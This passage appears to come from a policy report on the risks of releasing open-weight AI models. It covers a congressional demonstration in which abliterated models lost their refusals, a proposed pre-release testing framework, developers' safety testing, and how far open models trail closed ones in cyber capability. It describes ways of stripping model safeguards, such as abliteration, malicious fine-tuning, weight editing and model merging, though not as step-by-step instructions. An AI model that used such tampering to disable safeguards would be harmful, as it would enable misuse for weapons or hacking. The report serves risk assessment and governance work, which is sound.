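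The briefing gave lawmakers direct experience of a weakness that researchers had documented since 2023. Politico's account mentions no comparison with what the same person could find or plan using a search engine, so it doesn't establish the marginal risk. It also mentions no expert check of the answers, and an answer produced in three seconds may be wrong or obvious. One member said that the altered models answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but that doesn't show that anyone could build a bomb from the answer. The organisers concealed the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

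Counter-terrorism researchers have also begun more systematic tests. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), published in CTC Sentinel, reports a pilot in which abliterated open-weight models had almost no guardrails. This supports what members of Congress saw. To measure how much such models help, a demonstration would also need a comparison group with only the internet, as in RAND's 2024 study.

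### A proposed standard for releases, and what developers do

In November 2026, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai published a framework by Tse and colleagues, who consider it necessary to test maliciously fine-tuned versions of a model before releasing its weights. They also recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and testing against other kinds of tampering, such as editing the weights or merging two models.

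Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk is acceptable even after someone uncensors or maliciously fine-tunes it. Yellow-zone models need further precautions, such as giving researchers access before everyone else, and developers should suspend the release of red-zone models. The decision depends on how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. They don't combine these factors in a numerical formula, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same model.

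Tse and colleagues propose lighter requirements for open-weight models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. This could be too lenient if the closed models are very dangerous, because a model some way behind them could still do serious harm without its refusals, especially since closed models have safeguards that an open-weight developer can't enforce. Wallace and colleagues had recommended looking at absolute as well as marginal risk for a related reason. Tse and colleagues do recommend that developers periodically review whether the total increase in capability calls for a stricter threshold.

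Few developers appeared to come close to this standard in mid-2025. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta said it had tested its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not publish the methods or results. Alibaba reported a short test of whether Qwen 2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with safeguards removed. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published the following month, came much closer to what Tse and colleagues now recommend.

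Meta's current policy document is the second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer that acknowledges that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped. This makes testing before release more important, because Meta may never learn how people have altered or used a model they run on their own computers.

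Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners evaluated the model first. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such security work.

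The delay may have given defenders time to find and fix some flaws, but it gave Z.ai no control over the model after release. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, so this is partly the company's assessment of itself. In describing the release, Tse and colleagues mention safety evaluations but not whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to find out what an attacker could do with it, a step they call necessary elsewhere in the framework.

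### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models that performed similarly. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, agree fairly well. CAISI found it similar in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies gaps of about four and six months.

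Earlier estimates of the gap were larger. Epoch AI's 2024 range was about 5 to 22 months, and Casper and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that put it at 6 to 12 months. These figures cover different tasks, so they don't form a single trend, but AISI's two estimates both concern cybersecurity and show the gap narrowing. A few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly, as Kimi K3's results on the simulated network showed.

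The gap indicates roughly how long defenders have before a dangerous ability spreads from closed models, whose developers can restrict access, to open-weight ones. The gap AISI measured would give them 4 to 7 months to fix systems vulnerable to a new hacking ability.

Computing power limits who can benefit directly. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so its weights alone take up 160 GB at 4 bits each, compared with 35 GB for the largest Llama 2. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But once one such group publishes an altered version, anyone who can afford to run it can use it.

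The short gap also makes the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues less reassuring, because the trial tested leading closed models from the middle of 2025. If open-weight models trail by about as much in biology as in cybersecurity, which AISI's estimate does not establish, they would have caught up with those models by the first half of 2026. The trial would then be weak evidence of how much the best open-weight models can help now, with or without their refusals.
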